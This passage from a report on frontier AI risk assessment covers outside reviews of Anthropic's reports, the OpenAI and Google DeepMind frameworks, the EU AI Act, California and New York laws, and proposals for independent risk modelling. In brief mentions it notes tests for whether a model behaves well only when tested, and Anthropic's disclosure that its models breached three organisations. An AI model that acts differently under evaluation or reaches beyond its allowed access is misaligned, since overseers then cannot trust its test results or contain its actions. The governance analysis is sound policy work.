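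Outside reviewers can see more than the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of the February report. For this review, METR received a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. It also received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic says it redacts text that could help people misuse AI or that is commercially sensitive, and that it asks reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

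Anthropic still says only that it will "work towards" comprehensive outside review, and the reviews so far have been limited. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR had access to the model for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR said it was collecting evidence about capabilities, not verifying whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and another organisation, Frontier Design, as outside testers of that model too, but Anthropic again reached the verdict itself.

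### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and a "Critical" model could open up new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High models require safeguards before release, and Critical models also require them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide.

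Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for several dangers. The company runs tests that should warn it before a model reaches one of these levels, leaving some time to prepare safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case review before its public launch. The company also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach advanced levels of AI research ability.

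All three companies therefore assess capability first and likelihood later, if at all. The clearest difference is that Anthropic regularly assesses its models together, including unreleased ones, while the other two companies' frameworks mainly organise the evidence model by model. A combined assessment is more likely to reveal a weakness that many models share, such as a filter that isn't running.

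### Which of the researchers' techniques do companies use?

| Technique | Known use |
|---|---|
| Uplift trials and expert red-teaming | Part of Anthropic's standard process for frontier models |
| Replaying real conversations | OpenAI forecast the behaviour of its GPT-5 models |
| Structured safety arguments | OpenAI's safety cases, Google DeepMind's safety case reviews, the claims in Anthropic's Risk Report |
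| Altering a model's internal activity to check whether it behaves well only in tests | Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Pre-mortems | OpenAI's training guidelines call for them |

This table includes none of the techniques that produce a probability of harm. Anthropic judges a model's capabilities using automated tests, uplift trials, expert red-teaming and outside assessments. Its list doesn't include Bayesian networks, the six-step method of Murray and colleagues, or the probabilistic risk assessment of Wisakanto and colleagues. The misalignment argument in the August report comes closest to a risk model. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, describes it as more formal than Anthropic's treatment of weapons or automated research.

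Companies could be using quantitative risk models privately, but they might not be, for practical reasons. Jackson and colleagues point out that developers design most tests to be repeatable and to compare models, whereas a risk model needs data on what happens when determined people use a system in messy conditions. Companies also neglect simpler preparation that would help. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

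### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. A company that chooses another way has to show that its approach is adequate.

The Code requires a company to identify systemic risks, develop scenarios for them, build a risk model of each, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The company must also decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. This process is much closer to risk assessment in older industries than to a list of capability thresholds. However, the Code allows estimates to be expressed as numbers, broad bands or words, so an estimate of "low" could still comply.

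The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model and restrict the model's sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires companies to disclose what they do. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, assesses whether its models have reached them, and uses outside assessors. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far outsiders were involved. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including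 damage that an agent might do before any public release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

SB 53 doesn't prescribe a risk assessment method or a maximum level of risk, so a company could in principle comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. Publication still has some value, because the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and critics can compare companies' frameworks.

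New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it imposes largely the same duties as California's law, but companies have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. New York is also setting up an office to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A company can prepare for several laws at once, as Anthropic does with a single Frontier Compliance Framework for both SB 53 and the EU Code. This saves effort and could extend the stricter European requirements to the company's work elsewhere.

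### What counts as "state of the art"?

The EU Code requires risk modelling with methods that are at least "state of the art". Jackson and colleagues note that the Code doesn't specify which methods qualify, and that researchers haven't agreed on this either.

In a 1978 ruling on a law for licensing nuclear reactors, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguished three standards that such phrases can set. The weakest requires following the rules that most practitioners accept. A stricter one requires the most advanced technology in use, even if most practitioners haven't adopted it. The strictest requires the precautions that the latest science calls for, and the plant gets no licence if engineers can't yet take them.

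The choice would matter as much for AI. If "state of the art" means what leading companies do, then capability tests and a qualitative conclusion about risk may be enough, and the companies effectively set their own standard. If it means the most advanced published methods, companies may have to use quantitative risk models whose developers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The strictest German standard would raise the question of whether anyone may release a frontier model before researchers know how to assess it, much as Khlaaf argues.

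*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. It is a working paper by a group led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and it doesn't bind the Commission. Its 17 authors include Chin, Wisakanto and Papadatos, who have each helped to develop methods that might qualify as state of the art. This overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, and these three are among the people who know the methods best. But a regulator who relied on such a paper to decide which methods qualify should also consult people who have no method of their own to promote.

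A regulator could specify what a risk model must contain and let companies choose the method. For every model, it might require companies to list their scenarios, state their assumptions, give a range for each estimate and explain what evidence would change it. Companies could then switch to better methods without waiting for new rules. But a company could include everything required and still produce a bad estimate, so someone has to check the contents.

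### Who should build and check the risk models?

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom thought developers should produce at least a basic risk model and outside evaluators should challenge or extend it. This division of labour makes sense because the developer knows most about the system and should bear the cost of assessing it, while outsiders have less reason to want a reassuring answer.

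Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too. An organisation that earns money by helping a company with its risk model will be reluctant to find fault with it later, so the workshop's participants wanted different organisations to do the two jobs. Jackson and colleagues also suggest assigning evaluators at random, so that a company can't choose a lenient one. Random assignment works best with a large pool of evaluators, but people with the right expertise are scarce. Governments could enlarge the pool by paying for training and for evaluators' work, though this would take years.

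Secrecy is a harder problem because some of it is justified. A detailed risk model of a biological attack would show where beginners get stuck and how AI could help them. Under tiered disclosure, the public might see which scenarios a company considered and how the parts of the risk model connect. A regulator would also see the estimates, and a few vetted specialists would see the technical details. The workshop's participants thought a risk model's structure is often more useful to others, and less sensitive, than its exact numbers.

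Companies can use the same argument to withhold information that is merely embarrassing. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, a letter from the office of Representative Greg Casar listed questions that the company hadn't fully answered. These included which models, dates and types of test were covered by its review of 141,006 test runs, and whether it could now affirm that there were no other incidents. Answering these questions would do little to help anyone build a weapon. An independent reviewer who could read the full text and rule on each redaction would be a stronger check than one who could only comment on redactions the company had already made.

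Fear of lawsuits gives companies another reason to keep quiet. If a company reports a dangerous scenario before it has a remedy, a court might later treat the report as proof that the company knew about the danger. Participants therefore proposed a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for reports made in good faith. American aviation has a version of this. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects confidential reports of safety problems, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. The protection excludes accidents and crimes. An AI safe harbour would need similar limits, or a company could escape responsibility for recklessness by reporting it promptly.

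Some participants wanted a body like the IPCC, which compares independent climate models and publishes a joint assessment. Such a body could find out why two models of the same attack give different risk estimates. Jackson and colleagues warn that the IPCC works by consensus, which exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that climate change has sometimes outpaced its reports. AI companies and governments would have at least as much reason to want low figures. The new body could publish the highest and lowest credible estimates alongside any joint one, so that negotiators couldn't keep the alarming figures out of the report.

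A serious objection to all of these proposals is the time they take. If nine human experts each spent a month on each of the nine cyberattack scenarios, as the six-step method can require, one category of risk would take 81 months of part-time work. Anthropic published system cards for Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 within 60 days, and a company releasing models at that pace could not keep up if it started from scratch each time.

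Companies could share much of this work, though, because the number of criminal gangs, the damage an attack does and the strength of most victims' defences don't depend on which company made the AI system. A shared body could estimate these once, and each company would add only what its own model and safeguards change. But an error in the shared estimates would affect every company's assessment. Participants in the workshop generally preferred to update risk models when the evidence changes, for example after a new type of attack or a much more capable release, and not only on fixed dates.
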